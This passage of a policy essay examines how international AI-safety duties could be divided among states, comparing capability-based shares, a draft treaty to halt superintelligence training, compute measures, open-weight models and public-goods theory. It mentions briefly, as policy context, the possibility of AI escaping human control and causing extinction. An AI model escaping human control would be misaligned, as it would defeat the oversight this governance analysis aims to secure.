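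The three criteria improve on a single capability score because they separate a country's technology from its government's ability to regulate it. The Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking the group uses elsewhere in its report, has one part for the technology sector and another for government. A country could therefore rise in the ranking because its companies had become stronger, even if its regulators had not improved.

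The report also gives "technologically leading developers" the responsibility for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, while people affected by the models keep the right to supervise. "Developers" probably refers to companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek. If so, the most specific duty in the passage falls on them, and the report does not specify how much their host states owe.

### What it leaves blank

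The report has no formula, threshold or list of countries, and the three criteria can conflict. China's technological capacity would increase its share, since it has some of the world's strongest AI companies, but its development level would reduce it, since its income per person is much lower than that of the United States. Without weights for the criteria, China could argue for a modest share and the United States could argue for a large Chinese one, both citing the same sentence.

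It is also unclear whether a strong regulator raises or lowers a state's share under the third criterion. The group presumably thinks that a state with a strong regulator should do more because it is able to. But a government could then reduce its share by keeping its regulator weak. The International Court of Justice has partly dealt with this problem in environmental law by requiring states to seek, within their means, the information they need. The group proposes nothing similar for states that choose to remain incapable.

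The report also does not identify which duties should vary. A separate chapter lists the tasks of national governments, which include keeping AI laws up to date, testing and certifying high-risk systems, coordinating their own departments and monitoring risks throughout a system's life. The list is the same for all governments, rich and poor. The report distinguishes more clearly between governments, companies and researchers than between states.

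The two precedents don't fill these gaps, because they work differently from each other. Special and differential treatment often gives a country more time to meet the same rules as everyone else. Under the climate principle, a poor country may owe less for as long as it remains poor. If F had ten years to introduce safety tests, it would eventually have to run the same tests as the United States, but it might never have to if it owed less.

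States would also need to agree on who classifies them. At the World Trade Organization, members generally decide for themselves whether to call themselves developing countries. A similar rule for AI would let a state with powerful developers claim easier terms unless other members objected. The group suggests that a UN platform could gradually introduce binding obligations through treaties, so negotiators would presumably have to settle these questions later.

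### Who owes what in three other proposals

The Chinese government has been more cautious about dividing duties. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), released at a conference in Shanghai, calls on "all parties" to act. Most of its thirteen points begin with what "we need" to do, including timely risk assessments and a shared system for responding to emergencies, but they don't assign any state a particular share of the work. The exception is point 12, which encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones through joint laboratories, training, infrastructure and platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments.

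The plan therefore uses capability to decide who should help, but the help is voluntary. A year later, several Chinese government departments added some detail in an action plan issued on 17 July 2026. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), it covers eight areas, including better access to computing power and open-source development. The 2026 plan comes closer to stating what China itself will do, but it is a national policy that China can change, and it concerns sharing AI more than controlling it.

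Bailliet (2024), the UN's independent expert on human rights and international solidarity, supports equal duties for every state. Her report to the General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity*, gives all states, companies and civil society groups the same long list of recommendations. The list includes independent audits, continuous human rights assessments and ways for people to appeal against decisions made with AI. She wants governments and companies accused of discrimination to have to show how they used the technology.

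This equality makes sense for the harms that worry her most. A government that sorts asylum claims with a biased system harms the applicants through its own use of AI, so it doesn't matter how strong the country's models are or whether it hosts a frontier developer.

But the same list can be much harder for a poor state to follow. A proper audit that cost $200,000 would be a small expense for Germany but a large one for a country with a tiny justice budget. Bailliet refers to states' "respective capacities" in a passage on protecting spaces for communication, including internet access, but doesn't apply the idea to audits. She also proposes a UN fund for language models in all languages but doesn't specify who should pay into it.

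Another approach imposes the same limits on every state but gives the strongest states more power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it is safe to do so. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers such systems likely to cause human extinction.

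The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, the developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

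All parties would follow these limits, but the United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the treaty. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty. Inspectors representing both countries would have to approve every training run in the middle range, wherever it took place, so a Swiss university would need their approval to train a medium-sized model. In return, the council's members would pay the whole regular budget, and Switzerland would pay nothing towards it unless it joined the council.

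| Proposal | What every state owes | What stronger states owe |
|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | National laws, testing of high-risk systems, monitoring and cooperation | More than others, by an unspecified amount |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | General cooperation on development and safety | Voluntary help for developing countries |
| Bailliet | The same human rights safeguards | Nothing specific |
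| Scher and colleagues | The same limits on training, chips and research | The regular budget and most of the supervision, for the United States and China |

The draft treaty comes close to dividing the duty by capability, though it doesn't measure any state's capability. A ban on very large training runs places a heavy burden on the United States and China, whose companies are carrying them out, while a country without a frontier developer gives up only the possibility of such runs. A rule that applies equally to all states can therefore put most of the burden on those where the dangerous activity happens.

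Countries that are behind in AI could still object, because states could keep using models trained before the treaty, including ones above the new limit, but nobody else could train an equivalent. As with grandfathering in climate policy, the states that moved first would keep their advantage. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which would soften the objection but leave those countries dependent on the offer.

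The draft is also unlikely to be adopted soon. It acknowledges that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. It is more useful here as a worked example of equal limits than as a forecast of what states will accept.

### Measuring the strength of a country's models

A treaty that did count model strength would need a way to compare countries. The simplest is to compare the scores of each country's best model on an index that combines the results of many tests into one number. Scher and colleagues use such an index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to label models in one of their charts.

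An index that works well for ranking models is a poor basis for dividing a duty. Suppose the best models in three countries score 60, 40 and 20. Dividing the duty in proportion to those scores would give the countries 50%, 33% and 17% of it. If the index's publisher then dropped easy questions that had given every model 10 points, the scores would fall to 50, 30 and 10, and the shares would become 56%, 33% and 11%. The third country's share would fall by a third although none of the models had changed. A score of 60 also doesn't mean three times as much danger as a score of 20.

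A capability gap is easier to interpret when measured in time. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years. By this measure, China was almost level with the United States. But Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so China's duty would be far smaller if it were based on compute than if it were based on catch-up time.

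For safety, the catch-up time is probably the better guide. If today's best American model can help someone attack a hospital, a country six months behind may soon have an equally dangerous model, and it would need inspectors before then. Its smaller stock of chips would still matter because it limits how many copies of the model can run at once.

Regulators could instead measure the computing used to train each model. They can require developers to report that figure in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. But the figure quickly becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 3.3 × 10²³ a year later and 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. A state could build an equally capable model each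 year while its reported computing fell by about two-thirds annually.

All these methods can miss models that the public never sees. The internal research model in the Hugging Face break-in would not have appeared in a ranking of products, although it could evidently do harm. The host state could demand test results for such models, but other states would have to trust its report or send their own inspectors.

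### Whose capability is an open-weight model?

A developer makes a model open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable chips can then run a copy, and people with some expertise can train it further. The World Internet Conference group cites DeepSeek's models as an example of how openness spreads AI capabilities and lowers their cost.

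Suppose the strongest closed model is American and scores 60, and the strongest open-weight model is Chinese and scores 50. If states count models by where developers made them, and no other country has a model of its own, the United States has 55% of the total and China 45%. But a Kenyan company can download the Chinese model. If states instead count the best model available in each country, every country except the United States gets 50, including Kenya. With 193 countries, China's share falls from 45% to about 0.5%.

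This would be a bad rule for reducing risk, because China could shed nearly all of its responsibility by giving the model away, even though it would then lose control over who uses it. The rule would also be unfair to Kenya, because being free to download a model doesn't mean having the chips to run it. According to the World Internet Conference report, Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

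Counting the model only against China has the opposite problem. If an engineer in Brazil retrains a copy to write malicious software, the Chinese authorities can't recall the copy or inspect his office. Brazil can at least investigate him, so it would be strange to hold China responsible for the new version and ask nothing of Brazil.

A better division follows what each state can control at each stage. Before publication, the developer's host state can require tests and forbid the release, much as Norway can refuse to approve an oil field before extraction begins. After publication, the state where someone retrains or runs a copy is better placed to act. The host state should have to consider foreign misuse before allowing the release, because it will have few ways to prevent that misuse afterwards.

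The draft treaty partly follows this approach by making each state responsible for training within its jurisdiction, wherever the original model came from. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. Under the treaty, someone with a copy of R1 could keep using it and could train it further with up to 10²³ operations, about 2.5% of the original amount. They would need approval to use more than 10²² operations for this training.

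These limits would do little about a model that was already dangerous when its developer published it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states would then have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more intrusive measures. For open-weight models, that could mean monitoring many small users in countries that had no part in the decision to publish.

Openness can also count in a state's favour. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents open-source sharing as a way to make AI more accessible, with safety guidelines for open-source communities. China could claim a free model as part of its help for poorer countries, while another government counts the same model as a risk that China exported. Both could be right, because a model that helps a Kenyan clinic translate its records can also help a criminal write convincing fraudulent emails. States would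 therefore have to assess the benefits and risks separately.

### Would developers move to exempt states?

If weaker states owe less, developers have a reason to move to them. Suppose American safety rules cost a developer $300 million a year, and moving to State F costs $500 million once. If F is exempt from the rules, the developer recovers the cost of moving in twenty months. It then trains the same models under the supervision of six officials, so the exemption makes everyone less safe.

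The World Internet Conference group warns of a "barrel effect", in which a gap in one country's rules could become a risk to the whole world, just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. It doesn't explain how to reconcile this warning with lighter responsibilities for weaker states. Scher and colleagues are more consistent, insisting that a halt must cover all countries because developers in any country left out would continue towards superintelligence.

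The objection is strong for duties that apply to frontier training, but much weaker for many of the duties on Bailliet's list. Giving F several extra years to start auditing its welfare office's software would not lead any frontier developer to move there, although people who rely on the office would have less protection in the meantime.

For frontier training, all states can have the same minimum duties while richer states pay more of the cost. Suppose F needs $20 million a year to inspect the developer properly, and richer states pay $18 million of it, leaving F to pay $2 million. The developer then faces the same tests in F as in the United States, so it no longer saves money on safety by moving there.

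To provide such help, the World Internet Conference group suggests AI development funds through the World Bank and regional banks, long-term training for regulators, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Those targets are for building technological capacity, but lenders could set safety targets in the same way. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions if these incentives failed.

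Poor states have good reason to doubt that the money will come. The World Internet Conference group criticises most current assistance for being short-term and lacking continuous support. If the duties were binding and the help was voluntary, F could end up paying the full $20 million. But if F's duties began only when the money arrived, a developer could move there first and train its model without oversight.

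States could avoid that gap by requiring F to refuse permits for all large training runs until inspectors were in place. Six officials could do this, since refusing a permit takes far less expertise than evaluating a model. F would lose some investment while it waited, so richer states should have a deadline for providing the money.

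## How the four ways of counting compare

The richer states that pay for State F's inspectors would have to divide the bill, and their shares would depend on which of the four ways of counting they used. The figures are good enough to calculate the shares for only some of the four.

Compute has the best figures. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the United States and China. For the EU, MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives less than 5%, though the bank was repeating other people's estimates. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also suggests a low figure, finding that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than a single Amazon–Anthropic cluster in the United States.

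| | Developers | Compute on its territory | Deployment | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 70% of the most compute-intensive language models | 72% | Gap | Strongest models |
| China | Most of the rest | About 10% | Gap | Models about six months behind in late 2025 |
| EU | Small, no exact figure | Under 5% | Gap | Gap |
| United Arab Emirates | Hardly any | Gap (first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE planned for 2026) | Gap | Gap |
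| Switzerland | None | Gap | Gap | Weak models, strong ability to act |

A blank cell means a missing figure, not a zero. The deployment column is empty because states would first have to agree on what to count and then all collect the same data. The capability column has hardly any numbers.

The figures in the compute column could also change quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts 5 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, almost a quarter of the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. If the Emirates builds them all, a compute-based share that states agreed on in 2026 would soon be out of date.

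### A weighted share

States that could not agree on one basis might combine all four. Each state's share would be:

share = (w₁ × developers) + (w₂ × compute) + (w₃ × deployment) + (w₄ × capability)

Each of the four words stands for the state's fraction of the world total on that basis. The weights, w₁ to w₄, add up to 1 and determine how much each basis matters. All the states' shares then add up to 100% if each column does. If two states both claimed the same jointly trained model, the total would be more than 100%.

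The table below is only an illustration. It uses reported figures for American developers, American compute and Chinese compute. All the other inputs are invented, including everything in the last two input columns. One set of weights gives 40% each to developers and compute and 10% each to deployment and capability. The other set swaps these percentages.

| | Developers | Compute | Deployment | Capability | Share if training counts most | Share if use and capability count most |
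|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 72% | 25% | 45% | 63.8% | 42.2% |
| China | 25% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 19.0% | 23.5% |
| EU | 3% | 4% | 18% | 12% | 5.8% | 12.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Everyone else | 2% | 11.9% | 35.5% | 10% | 10.1% | 19.6% |

With the first set of weights, for example, the American share is (0.4 × 70) + (0.4 × 72) + (0.1 × 25) + (0.1 × 45) = 63.8%.

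Switching to the second set of weights cuts the United States' share by a third, the largest cut in percentage points. In relative terms the choice matters most to Switzerland, whose share more than triples, and to the EU, whose share more than doubles.

The Emirates seems to have little reason to prefer either set of weights, but only because both happen to treat developers and compute equally. It has chips but no developers, so its share would be 1.8% if states put the first set's whole 80% for training on compute, and 0.2% if they put it all on developers. China would prefer the weight on compute, which would make its share 13% rather than 25%. The United States' share would barely change (64.6% with the weight on compute, 63% with it on developers).

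This also shows a weakness of the formula. The counts of developers and compute largely measure the same activity, so a treaty that gives each a quarter of the weight gives frontier training half. Negotiators could present equal weights as neutral when they aren't. Better data can't settle the weights, because they depend on why a state should owe more. Governments would pick them as selectively as they pick equity criteria for their climate pledges.

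### Do AI risks add up?

A percentage share makes most sense if the total is the sum of the states' contributions, as it is for carbon emissions. Suppose State G has a 5% chance of causing an AI disaster in the next decade, State H has a 3% chance and State J has a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so a disaster caused by one state makes a disaster caused by another neither more nor less likely.

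The chance that G avoids a disaster is 95%. The chance that all three states avoid one is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.999 = 0.9206, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9206, or about 7.9%. In general, total risk is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the states, where p is each state's own risk.

Adding the three risks gives 8.1%, which is nearly the same. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two states both have a disaster, but these are rare when the risks are small. (For G and H, the overlap is 5% of 3%, or 0.15%.) Adding doesn't work when the risks are large. For two states with risks of 60% and 50%, it gives an impossible 110%, while the formula gives 80%.

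Small, independent AI risks can be divided much like tonnes of carbon dioxide. G causes about 62% of the total risk, H about 37% and J about 1%. If G halves its risk, the total risk falls to 5.5%. If J eliminates its risk, the total falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. J could fairly say that it has little to contribute. Its argument would be better than Switzerland's "drop in the ocean" argument, because nobody has accused J of taking more than its share.

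In practice, nobody knows the probabilities. Scientists can measure a country's emissions, but experts who disagree about whether AI could escape human control will not agree that one country's risk is 5% and another's is 3%. States would have to use something they can measure instead, such as compute, which is only loosely related to danger.

### Relocation, copies and the worst lock

Even if everyone knew the probabilities, they would not stay fixed. Suppose G adopts strict licensing and cuts its risk from 5% to 2%. If nothing else changes, the total falls to 5.0%. But if a developer moves to J and adds 3 percentage points to J's risk, the total returns to 7.9%. If J supervises the developer badly and the move adds 5 points instead, G's stricter law ends up raising the total to 9.8%.

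How likely this is depends on how much the law costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that companies choosing where to build data centres care most about how soon they can start running them. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, over 5% of its value. A safety review that delayed the opening by a year could therefore drive a project abroad, whereas one that inspectors carried out during construction might cost the company very little. The United States and the Emirates top Carnegie's ranking of countries by competitiveness, so a company that leaves one of them to open sooner has an obvious alternative in the other.

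Copying causes a different problem. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that trained models are easy to share and hard to control. Suppose G, H and J all use copies of one model, and there is a 3% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster wherever it runs. If the three risks were independent, the total would be 8.7%, but because the copies are identical, it is 3%. The chance of a disaster somewhere stays at 3% until all three states stop using the model, although fewer people are in danger each time one stops. It would not make sense to assign each state a third of the reduction.

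Now suppose all three store the weights of a dangerous model, and a thief needs only one copy. The chance of a successful theft is 1% in G, 1% in H and 30% in J, so the total is about 31%. Even if G and H spent billions and made their copies impossible to steal, the total would fall only to 30%. If J brought its security up to the others' standard, the total would fall to 3%. The formula for independent risks still works here, but a large effort by one state can't replace a missing effort by another. A share based on J's size or the number of developers it hosts might give J almost nothing to do, even though nearly all the useful work is in J.

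### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists have a name for something that benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it: a public good. States are tempted to let others pay for it, which economists call free riding. How strong the temptation is depends on how individual efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways. If three states put in 10, 6 and 1 units of effort, the result can be:

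- **The total, 17.** Cutting emissions works like this.
- **The smallest contribution, 1.** Hirshleifer called this the weakest link. A sea wall around an island protects everyone only as well as its lowest section.
- **The largest contribution, 10.** This is the best shot. If several states search for a vaccine, the world needs only the one that works.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that free riding is a smaller problem for weakest-link goods than for ordinary ones, and a larger one for best-shot goods. Someone who neglects their section of the sea wall floods their own house too, while someone who skips the vaccine research can still use the vaccine that others find. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly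 confirmed it.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, made similar distinctions between the goods that states provide for each other. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each. Limiting climate change depends on everyone's combined effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, and the last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. If the authorities there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease might have survived despite everything other countries had spent. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful attempt.

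The asteroid example gives more reason for optimism than Hirshleifer's result, because one country might pay for the whole project to save itself. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains when that happens. Suppose an AI safety project costs $10 billion. If the United States alone would gain $12 billion from it, it can pay for everything and still come out ahead. But if the United States would gain $6 billion, China $4 billion and everyone else $3 billion, the project is still worth having, but no single country has a reason to fund it alone, so they need to share the cost. If they divide it in proportion to their gains, they pay about $4.6 billion, $3.1 billion and $2.3 billion, and all of them benefit.

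Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find that many real cases fall between the pure types. These include "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. The stolen weights are like this, since G's 1% risk is small but not zero.

### Sorting four AI duties

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three types to AI safety, putting shared safety standards under total effort, basic monitoring in every country under weakest link, and research breakthroughs under best shot. The same method works for more specific duties.

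| Duty | What the result depends on | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing developers | Total effort while developers stay where they are, the weakest licensing state once they can move | Every state that hosts a frontier developer or could attract one |
| Securing model weights | Mainly the weakest holder | Every state where someone stores a copy |
| Funding safety research | The best single result | The states with the best researchers, and anyone who can help pay |
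| Reporting incidents | The weakest reporter | The state whose authorities can see the developer's records |

Licensing is the hardest to classify. If American developers could not leave, every improvement in American licensing would reduce the total risk, whatever other countries did. Blomquist and colleagues list "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with laxer rules, among the obstacles to shared standards. If developers can move, the laxest state with enough power and chips sets the standard for everyone. States without either, like most countries today, hardly affect the result.

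Securing weights resembles guarding nuclear material, which Barrett classified as a weakest-link problem, according to AI Impacts (2016). Smallpox could break out anywhere, but thieves can steal weights only from places that hold them. A treaty could therefore limit the number of links by forbidding developers to store their most dangerous models in countries with poor security.

Research looks like the easiest duty to share, because money from different countries adds up even if the benefit comes from a single discovery. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint safety project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international nuclear fusion experiment. The project would have its own computing power, leading experts, and access to AI models by agreement with their developers.

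But safety research is a best-shot good only if others can use what it discovers. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also makes models more capable. A better way to see how a model reasons could help engineers correct the model or build a stronger one, so a government might keep the method from its rivals. Even a published method has no effect until developers adopt it, and getting it used everywhere is closer to a weakest-link good.

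Barrett's chapter describes a good precedent for incident reporting. When SARS, a new disease, broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. International health rules then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Excellent reporting in Switzerland could not have made up for China's silence. The Medicare breach was similar, since Australia relied on one company in California to tell it about the breach. A list of reportable AI incidents could go out of date as the list of diseases did, so the duty should cover new kinds of incident as well as known ones.

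Some proposed duties don't fit any of the three types. A ban on very large training runs requires states to refrain from something, which Barrett calls mutual restraint. According to his table, reproduced by AI Impacts, this kind of good needs no cost sharing but is difficult to enforce. Assigning the United States 64% of a ban would make no sense, because complying only in part would break it.

### The case for a numerical share

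The best argument for giving each state a numerical share is that shared costs have to be divided. Suppose a joint inspectorate and research fund cost $500 million a year. Using the illustrative weights, the United States would pay $319 million if training counted most and $211 million if use and capability counted most. Under the same two weightings, the EU would pay $29 million or $64 million, and Switzerland about $1.5 million or $5 million.

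These differences are small compared with what is at stake. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year, so the whole $500 million would be about 0.05% of it. Governments could settle for an average of the two sets of weights and review it every few years. They would only have to accept the formula as a way to split a bill, even if it were wrong about who caused the risk. That would be easier than agreeing on carbon budgets, which governments might fight over for decades because the outcome affects entire industries.

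Assigning each state a number also brings in states that would otherwise do nothing. Switzerland hosts no frontier developer and could claim that California is responsible for the whole problem. If Switzerland owed $5 million and paid $1 million, its shortfall would be obvious. Nobody can check a vague promise to do one's part, and the European Court of Human Rights wanted Switzerland to quantify its emissions for much the same reason.

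Enforcement is the main difficulty. Barrett explains that a threat to punish a state for not contributing has to be credible and severe enough to matter. If the United States refused to pay its $319 million, the other members could hardly punish it by inspecting fewer developers, because that would endanger their own people. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States declined to join. A better threat would be to withhold something that only members receive. Chips are one possibility, because sellers can refuse to supply them, but this threat would not work against the country that designs them.

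Payment also leads to demands for influence. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have a large say over peacekeeping operations and pay most of the cost. Barrett notes that the more widely states share that cost, the more pressure there is to change who decides. A country that paid 1% of an AI inspectorate's budget would reasonably want some say in its decisions.

### The case for duties by role

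Duties by role are based on what each state can do. Under this approach, any state that hosts a frontier developer has to license and inspect it. Any state where a company stores dangerous weights has to make the company protect them. Any state where people use a model has to police its misuse and protect essential services.

In the hospital example, each of the four states would have its own task, from testing the model before release in the United States to securing the hospitals in Switzerland. These tasks can't be expressed as percentages of a total, and a state that does its own task badly can't make up for it by helping with another state's.

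This suits weakest-link problems, where a percentage would direct effort to the wrong place. It also works without the missing figures. A court can ask whether Switzerland set security rules for hospitals without knowing its share of world AI use. It fits the law better too, since due diligence already depends on a state's capacity to influence events.

Clear roles also make it harder for states to shift responsibility onto others. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a responsibility of the whole world could make leading developers and the states that host them less accountable. For example, if 193 governments are responsible for a model trained in San Francisco, the American government can blame the other 192.

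The weak point is that a role falls to whichever state has the power to carry it out, even if that state lacks the motive. The United States earns more from its AI developers than anyone else and fears falling behind China, so it has strong reasons to inspect them leniently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists this kind of competition among the reasons domestic regulation is not enough. Other states would need some right to check the host state's inspections.

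Roles can also overlap. At Stargate UAE, the Emirates and the United States both have some control, and each could say supervision was the other's job. A treaty could avoid this by giving both states the duty to supervise and naming one to lead.

Roles alone can be unfair to poor states, as State F's inspection bill shows. Shares are most useful here, because states can use them to decide who pays. Barrett's smallpox example supports combining the two. Only Somalia could find its own patients, but rich countries had good reason to help pay for that work, because eradication let them stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine.

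The combination should not let a state pay to avoid its role. Switzerland could meet much of its duty by paying for inspectors abroad, but the United States could not.
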